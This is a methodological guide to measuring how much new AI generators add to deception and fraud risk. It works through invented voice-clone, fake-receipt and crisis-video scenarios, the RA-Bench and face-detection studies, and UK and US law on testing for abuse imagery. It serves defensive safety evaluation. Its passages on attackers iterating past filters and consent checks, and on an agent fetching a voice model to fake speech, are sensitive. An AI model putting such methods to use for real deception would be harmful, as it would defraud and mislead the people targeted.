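Developers' choice of baseline varies too. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists as baselines human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether the baseline includes existing AI tools. This choice can decide the result, because a new voice generator may be much better than a human impressionist but barely better than the one a rival released last month.

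*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues for counting existing tools because a model adds little danger if it only repeats what anyone can already do cheaply. It recommends lighter checks for open-weight models well below the frontier, but adds that most current evaluations don't compare models systematically with such baselines. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that comparing each release only with earlier ones can let risk build up gradually, especially with open weights, which nobody can withdraw.

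A calculation with invented numbers shows how small increases add up. Suppose an attack succeeds 0.6% of the time, and each of five successive generators makes it 30% more likely to succeed than the last. After the fifth, the success rate is 2.2%, nearly four times the original rate. No single release adds more than about half a percentage point, so each would pass a rule that allows an increase of one point over the best existing tool. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises the same concern about shifting baselines.

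An evaluator can report two comparisons: one with the best tool available today, to show what this release adds, and one with a fixed set of tools from a stated date, to show how far the whole field has moved. If the release has downloadable weights, a hosted rival is a weak baseline because its developer may tighten the filters or shut it down, as OpenAI did with Sora 2.

The comparison group, which uses the older tool, should have the same time, money and instructions as the group using the new one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists unsanctioned use of AI by the comparison group among the threats to a trial. If participants given an older voice tool switch to a better one, the new generator will appear to add less than it does.

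### The chain from output to success

An attempt at deception has to get through several steps. The generator must produce something the attacker can use, the target must accept it as real, and the target must then do what the attacker wants:

P(success) = P(usable output) × P(accepted) × P(acted on)

In the cloned-voice example, again with invented numbers, the new generator gives the fraudster a usable clone in 60% of attempts. Of the fathers who hear a usable clone, 40% believe it is their daughter, and 10% of those send money. The older tool produces a usable clone in 30% of attempts, 20% of the fathers who hear one believe it, and again 10% of those send money.

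New generator: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2.4%

Older tool: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.6%

The absolute uplift is 1.8 percentage points, and the relative uplift is fourfold. Both figures are for a single attempt, and a fraudster can keep trying. If each attempt costs $5 with either tool, a success costs on average about $208 with the new generator ($5 ÷ 0.024) and $833 with the older one ($5 ÷ 0.006).

Success at each of the first two steps only doubled, so a tester who measured acceptance alone would have reported half the relative uplift. The last step limits overall success to 10%, even for a generator that always produced a perfect clone and convinced every father, unless it also changed how many of them paid. If banks introduced a check that stopped half the payments, the absolute uplift would fall to 0.9 points, but the new generator would still be four times as effective as the older tool.

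### When the steps depend on each other

The multiplication is exact only if the tester measures each step among the attempts that passed the previous one. Murray and colleagues apply the same rule to cyberattacks, asking experts to estimate the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous one has. Results from separate studies rarely meet this condition. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists the dependence between steps as one of the main obstacles to quantifying AI risk.

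Differences between targets can cause a large error. Suppose half of fathers are trusting and half are wary. In the trusting half, 70% accept the clone, and 18% of those who accept it pay. In the wary half, 10% accept it and 2% of those pay. The average acceptance rate is 40% and the average payment rate is 10%, as before, so multiplying the averages again gives 2.4%. But most of the fathers who accept the clone come from the trusting half, and the true success rate is

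0.6 × (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02) = 3.8%

The tester could avoid the error by measuring payment only among fathers who accepted the clone, which gives 16% instead of 10%.

The quality of the fake can also affect more than one step. The worked example assumes that fathers who accept the voice are equally likely to pay whichever tool produced it. But a father who is almost sure may still phone his daughter to check, which a father with no doubts wouldn't do. If the better clone raised the share of accepting fathers who pay from 10% to 20%, its success rate would be 4.8%, eight times the older tool's.

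Combining results from different fakes can instead overstate the danger. Viewers may believe a clip of a flooded street more often than one of a flooded hospital, but share the hospital clip more often if they believe it. Multiplying the belief rate for the street clip by the sharing rate for the hospital clip would overstate the danger of both.

Social media raises a further difficulty, because people also share clips they don't believe. The simple chain treats every step as necessary and counts those shares as zero. The chance that a given viewer shares the clip is really

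P(usable) × [P(accepted) × P(shares if accepted) + P(not accepted) × P(shares if not accepted)]

Suppose the first two steps have the same rates as in the voice example, and that 10% of people who believe the clip share it, as do 2% of everyone else. The success rate is then 3.1% with the new generator and 1.1% with the older tool. Both rates are higher than the simple chain predicts, but the relative uplift drops from fourfold to just under threefold, because a crude fake can spread without convincing anyone.

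### Deciding what result would change the release

Koessler and colleagues recommend setting limits in advance because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. Where AI adds to an existing danger, they would have a company estimate the baseline, then set the limit, and only then estimate the increase. They suggest, for example, a limit stating that the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of damage must not increase by more than a set number of percentage points.

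For the voice generator, a developer might decide to delay release if the model adds more than one percentage point to the fraudster's chance of success. The developer also has to decide how to treat uncertainty. Suppose a test of 1,000 simulated attempts with each tool produces 24 successes for the new generator and six for the older one. The estimated uplift is 1.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 2.9. The new generator almost certainly helps the fraudster, but the uplift could still be below the one-point limit. The release waits if the developer has to prove that the uplift is below the limit, but goes ahead if a critic has to prove that it is above. Unless the developer settles this before the test, it can choose whichever rule it prefers after seeing the results.

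A relative limit has the same problem. In the same test the ratio is four, with an interval from about 1.6 to 9.7, so the true ratio could be above or below a twofold limit. Anthropic set such a limit for experts' work on biological protocols, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 came just under it, at 1.97 times.

Absolute and relative limits can also lead to opposite decisions about the same harm. For example, a generator might raise the success rate of forged receipts from 30% to 36%, and that of fake executives phoning a bank from 0.01% to 0.1%. The rate for receipts rises by six percentage points, or a fifth, while the rate for calls rises by only 0.09 points but becomes ten times as high. A limit of one percentage point would block the release because of the receipts alone, and a limit of a twofold increase would block it because of the calls alone.

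Koessler and colleagues prefer absolute figures, and contrast heart attacks with shark attacks to show that doubling a very rare danger may harm fewer people than slightly increasing a common one. In 10,000 attempts of each kind, the generator would add 600 successful receipts and only nine successful calls. At $900 each, the extra receipts would cost insurers $540,000, but a single call to a bank can cost far more. Wu and colleagues cite a report of a voice-cloning scam at the Italian bank Fideuram in which fake executives triggered €95 million in overseas transfers. An absolute limit therefore works better when it covers expected losses as well as successes.

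Relative uplift still matters because it affects how many people try. If the fraud on the father brings in $500 on average, a fraudster loses $333 per success with the older tool and earns $292 with the new one. A rise of 1.8 percentage points in the success rate would then make the fraud profitable. A test with a fixed number of attempts can't detect a rise in the number of attacks, which Murray and colleagues treat as a separate kind of uplift from a rise in the success rate.

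A developer can combine both concerns in one rule. It might release the voice generator if the uplift is below half a point, require a consent check if it is between half a point and two points, and hold the model back if the uplift is above two points or a success costs less than the fraud usually earns. Koessler and colleagues would let such limits inform the decision but not settle it automatically, for instance by requiring extra tests or the board's approval, because risk estimates are still unreliable. Requiring a consent check is not an option for downloadable weights, since users can remove it.

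## Running the generator: effort, cost and legal limits

Once the scenario is written, a tester has to use the generator as the attacker would. Judging the first output from a single prompt is easiest, but it usually understates what the generator can do. A policyholder hoping to get $900 for a laptop wouldn't give up because the first fake receipt had the wrong total. They would ask for a correction or start again, and send the insurer only the best result.

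A single failure is also weak statistical evidence. A generator that succeeds on half its attempts will fail a one-attempt test half the time. Even 20 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### The attacker's budget

A fair test gives the person playing the attacker a fixed budget and records how they spend it. For the forged receipt, the plan might look like this:

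| Condition | Limit set before the test | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 20 outputs | Every prompt and output, including refusals and discarded results |
| Choosing the best | The person playing the policyholder submits one receipt | Who chose, and how long it took |
| Reference inputs | Two photos | The files and the right to use them |
| Editing rounds | Five per output | The picture after each round |
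| Post-processing | The phone's own photo editor | The file before and after |
| Other tools | One free chatbot | Its version and what it contributed |
| Labour | Three hours, with no expert help | Minutes spent and any hints from staff |
| Money | $10 | Subscriptions, charges per image and hardware |

These limits should match the actor in the scenario. The three people spreading false crisis footage have a paid video generator, so they would get more attempts than the policyholder. A refusal uses up an attempt, but the tester should count it separately from a poor output.

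Reference files can greatly change a test's results. In RA-Bench, Liang and colleagues compared videos generated from text alone with videos that also started from a real photograph. On average, detection programs built on language models recognised 70.5% of the text-only videos as AI-generated, but only 42.7% of those with a real first frame and 28.3% of those with a real first and last frame. Seven older detectors didn't show this pattern, so it isn't a general rule. Still, a test that leaves out reference files could miss much of what a generator can do.

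Editing should also have its own limit. Wu and colleagues recommend testing a series of edits, because an attacker can repair visible flaws one at a time. Whether these repairs work depends on how well the generator preserves the rest of the picture and whether its filters respond consistently as the requests change. Evaluators can see where an attempt failed if they record each round.

The comparison group needs the same extra tools, or the tester may credit a new image generator with an improvement that came from the photo-editing software.

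### What repeated attempts add

If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

RA-Bench provides real data for this calculation. All five reviewers labelled 633 of its 16,056 generated clips as real, so p is about 3.9%. Each generator had made one clip per scene from a shared prompt, with no revisions. With 20 attempts, the formula gives

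1 − (1 − 0.039)^20 ≈ 55%

Five attempts would give 18%, and 75 attempts about 95%. The 55% figure is misleading, mainly because scenes differ in difficulty. The generator may easily fake a static shot of a flooded field but fail every time on a crowd running through smoke. A test with one attempt per scene may therefore hide less of the danger than these figures suggest.

Suppose the generator succeeds 30% of the time on one scene in ten and 1% of the time on the rest. The average is still 3.9%, but 20 attempts at a randomly chosen scene would produce at least one success only 26% of the time. Any variation in success rates between scenes lowers this chance, because many of the extra attempts go to easy scenes that have already worked or hard scenes that almost never will.

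The 3.9% is also an average across nine generators of very different quality. Reviewers recognised 68.6% of the clips from downloadable models as generated, compared with 52.9% of those from hosted services. An evaluator assessing one generator needs to measure that generator's own rate. The formula can also err in the other direction, since a person who learns from each failure may do better on the tenth attempt than on the first.

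The tester can avoid assuming equal difficulty by making many outputs for each scene. If c of N outputs succeed, the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one success is

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. With 40 outputs and two successes, a selection of 20 has a 76% chance of including at least one. The tester calculates this for every scene and then averages the results.

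### Someone has to pick the winner

A convincing clip among 20 helps the attacker only if they can find it. An attacker who chose at random would succeed 3.9% of the time, no matter how many clips they made. If they instead recognised 80% of the convincing clips but wrongly approved 10% of the others, they would succeed about 23% of the time by making 20 clips and posting one they had approved. Reaching 55% would require judging every clip correctly, and that figure does not allow for differences between scenes.

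The person who picks the fake should therefore have the same skills as the actor in the scenario. A forensic analyst might pick a better fake than that actor would, and a colleague in a hurry might pick a worse one. Whoever picks the fake also shouldn't judge whether it is convincing, because they have already decided that it is.

Some attackers don't need to pick their best output. The group with the crisis footage could post all 20 clips and let viewers decide which to share, although the bad ones might attract moderators' attention. The fraudster on a live phone call can't generate 20 replies and play the father the best one.

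The number of attempts affects uplift as well. Suppose an attempt succeeds 4% of the time with the new generator and 1% of the time with the older tool, and that the attacker always recognises a success:

| Attempts with each tool | New generator | Older tool | Absolute uplift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1% | 3 points | 4.0 |
| 20 | 56% | 18% | 38 points | 3.1 |
| 100 | 98% | 63% | 35 points | 1.6 |

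A developer could make the absolute uplift look small by allowing only one attempt, or make the ratio look small by allowing 100. Evaluators should fix the number of attempts beforehand, and preferably report results for several limits.

### What an attempt costs

Wu and colleagues point out that price and speed determine how many outputs an attacker can make and review. If a clip costs 50 cents and someone earning $20 an hour spends a minute checking it, each attempt costs about 83 cents. At a success rate of 3.9%, a convincing clip costs about $21 on average, assuming the checker makes no mistakes. If the price per clip fell to two cents, a convincing clip would still cost about $9, mostly for labour. A test that reports only the developer's price list could therefore badly understate the cost of an attack.

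Running a downloadable model removes the charge per clip, but the attacker pays for hardware, electricity and maintenance. How much of this cost to count depends on the attacker. A fraudster who already owns a gaming computer pays little extra, while one with only a phone has to buy or rent a machine.

### When an agent does the work

An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and reading the results, could take over much of this labour. *From Text to Action* (Petersson, Wretblad and Backlund, 2024) tested whether agents could produce fake audio. Each agent had a 15-minute recording of a person's voice, a phrase to fake in that voice, and a computer terminal where it could write and run its own programs.

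The task had four levels. At the easiest level, the agent could use any voice. At the medium level, the phrase already appeared in the recording. At the hard level, a ready-made model of the person's voice was available online, and at the hardest level there was no such model. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini completed only the easiest level. With the larger GPT-4o, the agent also produced an out-of-context statement from the recording. It downloaded the ready-made voice model and made a high-quality fake only after the researchers hinted at whose voice it was. It failed the hardest level.

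Without the hint, the agent would have had to compare several voice models with the recording and choose the right one. It had shown only that it could run a voice model. A tester who forgot to record the hint as human labour would have credited the agent with choosing the model too.

Petersson and colleagues didn't think the results justified a pause in development under the AI companies' own safety policies. They took the difference between the two models as a sign that later models might do better, and noted that a more specialised setup could change the outcome.

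The study is now a poor guide to what agents can do. Voice cloning today takes only a short sample, so at the hardest level an agent might only need to run a downloadable model, or call a hosted service and get past its consent check. A new version of the test could keep the four levels, since they show where an agent gets stuck, but add limits on running time, computing costs and the number of runs. People would also have to listen to the results, because the original task required only an audio file.

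### What testers may not generate

A tester may commit a crime each time a model generates a sexual image of a child, so they can't simply run 20 prompts and count the successes. UK law bans creating, possessing or distributing such images, including generated ones. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, acknowledged as a Home Office minister that companies were either legally blocked from testing whether their models could make this material or faced significant legal risk in doing so, and so couldn't tell when their safeguards failed. The same applied to extreme pornography and to intimate images made without consent.

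The UK government proposed to let authorised testers examine models before release, as the BBC reported in *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, it named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks abuse imagery online, as possible testers. The resulting *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026).

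Section 111 of the Act, in force since 29 June, allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. Testers are protected only if such regulations have been made and they or their organisation are authorised. The regulations may attach conditions and fees, and may make it an offence to break the conditions.

The defence can cover many offences, including making indecent images of children, creating or sharing intimate images of adults, and possessing extreme pornography. It can also cover a new offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images, which carries up to five years in prison but was not yet in force in August 2026. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, this offence targets people who optimise models for abuse, not AI developers.

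However, the list leaves out another new offence, in force since June. Section 99 bans making, adapting or supplying a generator of fake intimate images, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. An evaluator who modified a downloadable model to see how easily it produced such images might therefore have to rely on that offence's own defences. These include acting to prevent or investigate crime, and taking all reasonable steps to stop anyone using the generator on people who haven't consented.

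In September 2025, US federal law did not protect testers, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025). Arkansas had exempted adversarial testing from a state law on possession, but this doesn't protect anyone from federal prosecution. *HB1877* (Arkansas Legislature, 2025) also defines adversarial testing as work done in collaboration with an AI developer, so an outside evaluator who downloaded a model and tested it alone would fall outside the definition.

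Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Mithani that Congress should pass a narrow safe harbour, a law that shields testers from prosecution. The Justice Department could also promise not to prosecute, as it did for good-faith security research in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw the promise. Critics fear that offenders would pose as testers. Pfefferkorn suggested limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. This would reduce that risk but would make independent evaluators rely on the company they want to examine. In January 2026, after users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, Pfefferkorn urged Congress to hold immediate hearings on the idea, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*.

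Testers who clone voices need separate legal advice. The UK testing defence covers sexual and obscene material, so even an authorised tester couldn't use it to justify cloning an unwilling person's voice for a fraud test. Privacy and fraud laws vary between countries, and the safest course is to clone only the voices of people who have agreed in writing to what the tester will make, who will hear it and when the tester will delete it.

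An evaluator with legal permission may still be unable to finish a test on a hosted service. AI companies often block safety research through their terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws, according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025). If a company closes the account after six of 20 planned attempts, the evaluator should report the six attempts and the suspension, not a success rate out of 20.

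### Testing with substitutes

Consenting actors are the best substitute for victims of impersonation, because people who know them can judge the likeness. The tester should use the kind of recording the scenario allows, such as 30 seconds from a public video, because a clean studio sample would give the simulated fraudster an unrealistic advantage. Results for actors may not carry over to celebrities, who may appear many times in a model's training data and whose names a hosted service may block. A father who has agreed to hear a clone of his daughter's voice may also listen more suspiciously than one who gets an unexpected call at work.

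A test in which an actor supplies a valid consent recording doesn't show how well the service's consent check works. To test the check, the actor can agree to the experiment but withhold the recording that the service requires. The service should then refuse to clone the actor. If it doesn't, it has cloned only someone who agreed to take part in the experiment.

A tester can avoid using anyone's likeness by generating a portrait of a person who doesn't exist, and can likewise invent the shop on a receipt. The portrait can show how realistic the generator's faces are, but not whether the generator can copy a particular face. The receipt may be too easy to pass off as real, because the claims handler has never seen a genuine one and can't notice a misplaced logo. It may also be too hard, because a familiar brand would have made the claim more believable. Getting a real shop's permission to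 imitate its receipts would solve both problems.

Harmless tasks can test the skills needed to make a harmful item without producing it. A generator that can make a creased restaurant menu with every price legible can probably handle the lettering on a fake receipt. But the menu doesn't show whether the sums on the receipt would add up, or whether a hosted service would refuse to make one.

Testers without authorisation may be legally limited to harmless tasks when assessing whether a model can produce child abuse imagery. Thorn, a charity that builds child-protection technology, suggests that a model able to depict children and, separately, nude adults should count as capable of making abuse images. An evaluator can then identify a danger without creating anything illegal, but can't determine how realistic the images would be, how many attempts an offender would need or whether the safeguards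 would work.

A model that fails the substitute test isn't necessarily safe either. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary experiments in which researchers filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children. The model could still produce a picture of a child wearing glasses. If a model fails to draw children after a few prompts, the evaluator may have stopped too early.

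## Testing whether people take the output for real

To find out whether people take generated outputs for real, testers usually show them a mix of real and generated items and ask which are which. Small design choices can change the results a great deal. In three 2026 studies of generated faces, participants' accuracy ranged from worse than chance to 85%, even though all three studies took their real faces from the same photo collection.

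### Setting up the test

Each real item should match a generated one in subject, resolution, file format and length, as real recordings in an arena should. Otherwise viewers could use those differences to tell real items from generated ones without looking for signs of AI.

Liang and colleagues built RA-Bench around such pairs. They cut 675 public videos of wars, floods, accidents and other crises into 5,774 short clips. Volunteers rejected unsuitable clips, and the researchers removed near-duplicates and checked licences, which left 1,830 clips. Google's Gemini then wrote a description of each clip, and every generator received that description and the clip's first frame, so a real clip and its imitations open on the same picture. The researchers also saved every clip with the same video codec.

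Viewers may still have been able to use differences in length, resolution or frame rate to tell which clips were real. The real clips last about 10 seconds on average, whereas the researchers aimed for generated clips of two to eight seconds. They also kept each generator's own resolution and frame rate. A tester can check for this problem by giving a simple program only those three properties of each file. If the program can separate real clips from generated ones, viewers may be able to as well.

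The tester also has to hide where each item came from and show the items to each viewer in a different random order. Ideally, no viewer sees two versions of the same scene, because they may compare the second with the first. RA-Bench has up to ten versions of each scene, and each of its 20 reviewers judged about 15% of the clips. If the clips were assigned at random, a reviewer would have seen at least two versions of nearly half the scenes.

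The viewers in a test, and the screens they use, should match those in the scenario being assessed. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people online, and those using phones scored 3.65 percentage points lower than those using computers. Participants used their own devices, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the people in each group rather than between the devices.

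### Enough items as well as enough viewers

A test with thousands of judgements can still be too small if it has only a few items. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips, half of them real. Five designers made the generated clips with three techniques and picked the best results. Google's Veo 3 produced video from text, LTX Video animated still pictures, and Wan VACE extended real clips beyond the edges of the frame (outpainting).

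Participants judged 60% of the clips correctly. They recognised 79% of the animated stills as generated, but only 49% of the outpainted clips and 43% of those made from text. They recognised 64% of the real clips as real.

The study collected 3,132 judgements, but each technique had only six clips. If one text-to-video clip had an obvious fault, it could change that technique's score by many points. Each technique also used only one model, so the results can't show whether text-to-video is the more convincing technique or Veo 3 is a better model than LTX Video.

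The uncertainty in a deception rate has several sources. If V viewers each judge the same I items, the standard error (SE) is roughly

SE² = σv²/V + σi²/I + σe²/(V × I)

where σv is how much viewers differ in how easily they are fooled, σi is how much items differ in how convincing they are, and σe is the remaining randomness. Adding viewers does nothing to reduce the middle term. Suppose viewers differ with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and items with one of 20, and the deception rate is around 50%. With 100 viewers and 50 items, the 95% margin of error is about 6.4 points. Recruiting 1,000 viewers would reduce it only to 5.6 points, while showing the original 100 viewers 200 items would reduce it to 4.1.

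The analysis should treat both viewers and items as samples from larger groups. A tester can do this with a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each viewer and each item its own adjustment, or by recalculating the result many times after redrawing both viewers and items at random. Sarfraz and colleagues used an ordinary logistic regression, which treats the judgements as independent, so their p-values of less than 0.001 probably overstate how certain the differences are. Clips of the same scene aren't independent either, so a tester who redraws items should keep all versions of a scene together.

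### Why percent correct misleads

RA-Bench's reviewers correctly judged whether a clip was real or generated about 61% of the time. Calling every clip generated would have scored about 90%, because only about one clip in ten was real.

Scoring viewers only on the generated items has the opposite problem, because a viewer can catch nearly all of them by distrusting everything. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues gave 19 AI models the same task as the people in Kim and Kim's experiment. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96% of the generated portraits but also called 68% of the real photographs AI-generated.

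Signal detection theory separates a viewer's ability from this kind of leaning. It needs two rates. The hit rate is the share of generated items that viewers call generated, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real items that they call generated. Sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The theory assumes that every item gives the viewer some impression of fakeness and that the viewer flags an item when this impression exceeds a personal threshold. The impressions from real and generated items each form a normal curve, and d′ is the distance between the two peaks. A d′ of 0 means that viewers can't tell real items from generated ones.

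The position of the threshold is the response bias:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means participants tend to answer "real", and a negative c means they tend to answer "generated". Some researchers count "real" answers as hits instead, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.

Even when real and generated items are weighted equally, percent correct can hide a large difference in ability. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.6% in the portrait test and adults in their 20s scored 88.5%. But the model's d′, which measures the ability to tell real from generated portraits separately from any bias towards one answer, was 3.4, while theirs was about 2.4. The model was biased towards answering "generated". It flagged all 132 generated portraits but also 23% of the real ones, which lowered its percent correct to about the same level as theirs.

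A hit rate of 100% needs a correction because z(100%) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of items, and does the same for false alarms. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people recognise AI teammates, gives the formula. For Claude Fable 5, the correction changes 132 out of 132 to 132.5 out of 133, or 99.6%, which gives a z of 2.67.

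### Working it through on RA-Bench

RA-Bench's 20 reviewers were university students who had practised with the labels beforehand. They saw one clip at a time, could replay it or look at 16 still frames, and answered "real", "uncertain" or "generated". Each clip received three judgements, for a total of 53,550.

The reviewers called real clips generated in 22.8% of judgements and generated clips generated in 60.3%. Counting "uncertain" as not flagged gives

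d′ = z(0.603) − z(0.228) = 0.26 + 0.75 ≈ 1.0

Counting "uncertain" as flagged raises the two rates to 28.1% and 66.1%, but d′ is still about 1.0. This choice could matter in a test with more uncertain answers, so the tester should decide in advance how to count them.

The table gives the results of the same calculation for each generator. Its last column shows clips that reviewers called real in all five judgements described below.

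| Generator | Called generated | d′ | Called real five times out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 40.7% | 0.5 | 159 clips (10.4%) |
| Kling 3.0 Standard | 45.1% | 0.6 | 160 (8.9%) |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | 55.9% | 0.9 | 74 (4.1%) |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 59.7% | 1.0 | 74 (4.1%) |
| Hailuo 2.3 Fast | 63.0% | 1.1 | 47 (2.6%) |
| LTX-2.3 | 64.6% | 1.1 | 49 (2.7%) |
| Wan 2.2 Lightning | 66.6% | 1.2 | 40 (2.2%) |
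| Wan 2.2 | 67.5% | 1.2 | 21 (1.1%) |
| OmniWeaving | 75.8% | 1.4 | 9 (0.5%) |

Every row uses the same false-alarm rate, so d′ ranks the generators in the same order as the share of clips that reviewers caught. d′ becomes useful for comparing these results with another study, whose reviewers may be more or less inclined to call a clip fake.

Reviewers called 71.9% of the real clips real, so a perfect generator would have had a deception rate of about 71.9% in this test, not 100%. Seedance 2.0 scored 51.9%.

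One reviewer flagged 18.8% of the generated clips and another flagged 87.5%. Pooling responses from people with such different thresholds usually makes d′ too low. Suppose two viewers both have a d′ of 2, but one flags 50% of the fakes and 2% of the real items, while the other flags 98% and 50%. Their pooled rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only 1.3. A tester should therefore calculate d′ for each viewer and then average the results. The values in the table come from pooled rates and probably understate what a typical reviewer could do. The ranking seems more reliable, because it stays the same whichever reviewer Liang and colleagues leave out.

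The three original reviewers all called 1,080 generated clips real. Two more people then judged these clips and agreed that 633 of them (59%) were real. If every clip had been equally convincing and every reviewer equally suspicious, only about 11% would have passed this second round, so some clips are evidently much more convincing than others.

However, the two extra reviewers judged only these candidates, so their verdicts may partly reflect a general tendency to answer "real". Putting the real clips through the same five judgements would have provided a comparison. If each judgement independently had a 71.9% chance of being "real", only 19% of the real clips would have passed all five.

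### One item or two

RA-Bench and Synthetic Realities both showed viewers one clip at a time. Sarfraz and colleagues call their task "forced choice" because it allowed only two answers, but the term often means a test in which viewers see a pair of items and have to pick out the generated one. Arenas could run a paired test of this kind.

Showing pairs removes the effect of a general leaning, because even someone who distrusts everything must choose between the two. It also makes the task easier. If viewers have no leaning and judge each item separately, their expected scores are

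One item: Φ(d′/2)

Two items: Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ reverses z and turns a position on the normal curve back into a percentage.

| d′ | Correct with one item | Correct with two items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 1.0 | 69% | 76% |
| 1.4 | 76% | 84% |

Viewers who score 76% on pairs are no better at telling real from generated than viewers who score 69% on single items. This conversion is only approximate for closely matched pairs. Two clips that open on the same frame, for example, let a viewer compare details directly, which may raise the pair score more than the formula predicts.

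Forced choice is good for finding small differences between generators, because bias no longer obscures them. But its error rate, like that of an arena's paired comparisons, can't substitute for a deception rate.

### Why studies of faces disagree

The main review of the earlier research is Diel, Lalgi and colleagues' *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024), a meta-analysis of 56 papers. Its preprint was titled *As good as chance*, which is how well researchers then thought people could detect deepfakes. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still face images, with 13,197 participants, and found 56.1% accuracy. People did better on real faces than on generated ones, and results varied greatly between studies.

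Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When fakes feel real*, found that generated faces could look more real than photographs, an effect known as hyperrealism. At the University of Florida, they scanned the brains of 147 people while showing them 40 real and 40 generated faces. Each face appeared for six seconds, the last three with a rating scale beneath it. On a converted scale from −5 (certainly fake) to 5 (certainly real), younger adults rated generated faces 0.43 on average and real ones 0.18. Adults aged 60 to 89 rated generated faces 1.28 and real ones 0.17. Natalie Ebner, who led the study, said people were "actually worse than just guessing" in the University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why*.

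The generated faces came from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is an older type of generator. The researchers hand-picked these faces from a much larger set, leaving out those with obvious faults, but chose the real photographs at random. An attacker would also pick the best fakes, so this is a reasonable test of what a determined person could do with StyleGAN2. It is weaker evidence about the generator's typical output and provides no direct evidence about newer models. The statistical model accounted for differences between participants but not between images, which makes the small effect among younger adults less certain.

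In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found no hyperrealism with faces from Adobe Firefly. Firefly is a diffusion model, the type that largely replaced GANs. Participants judged 74% of the real faces and 43% of the generated ones to be real. Kim and Kim's participants did much better on portraits that ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 had made in July 2025 by recreating real photographs.

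| Study | Generated faces | Viewers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washburn and colleagues | StyleGAN2, hand-picked | 147, aged 18–37 and 60–89 | Generated faces rated more real |
| Ivory and colleagues | Adobe Firefly | 172, aged 18–30 | 65.5% correct, d′ of 0.85 |
| Kim and Kim | ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 1,664, aged 20–69 | 85.2% correct |

The studies also differed in how they selected the fakes, how long people could look and who took part, so their results don't show that newer generators are easier to detect. In the portrait experiment, accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their 20s to 66% among those in their 60s. *Can You Trust What You See?*, a 2026 literature survey, describes an experiment in which detection rates were substantially lower for images from more advanced models.

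An average over many generators and groups of viewers is a poor substitute for testing the generator in question. It helps to include output from an older, well-studied generator in the same test. If viewers also catch unusually few of its fakes, the new generator may be less exceptional than it looks.

### Trained and expert viewers

Insurers, newsrooms and government agencies may train their staff to spot fakes, so tests of some scenarios need trained viewers. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 US intelligence analysts in 2024. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute session on common faults such as waxy skin and malformed text, and then judged 40 more. Half the analysts saw image set A first, and the others saw set B first.

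Before training, the analysts were correct about 72% of the time. Members of the public had scored about 75% on the larger collection these images came from, so professional experience gave no obvious advantage.

The researchers report that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, mostly because analysts became better at recognising real images. Their regression results suggest a smaller gain that came mostly from generated images. Both groups received the training, and the 9 points are the difference between the two groups' improvements. The coefficients imply that accuracy rose from 72% to 73% in one group and from 68% to 78% in the other, an average gain of between 5 and 6 points. The same calculation gives a gain of about 8 points on generated images and only 3 on real ones.

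The paper's signal-detection analysis does average over the two groups. In that analysis, d′ rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003) with no significant change in bias, so the training probably did help, though by less than the headline figure.

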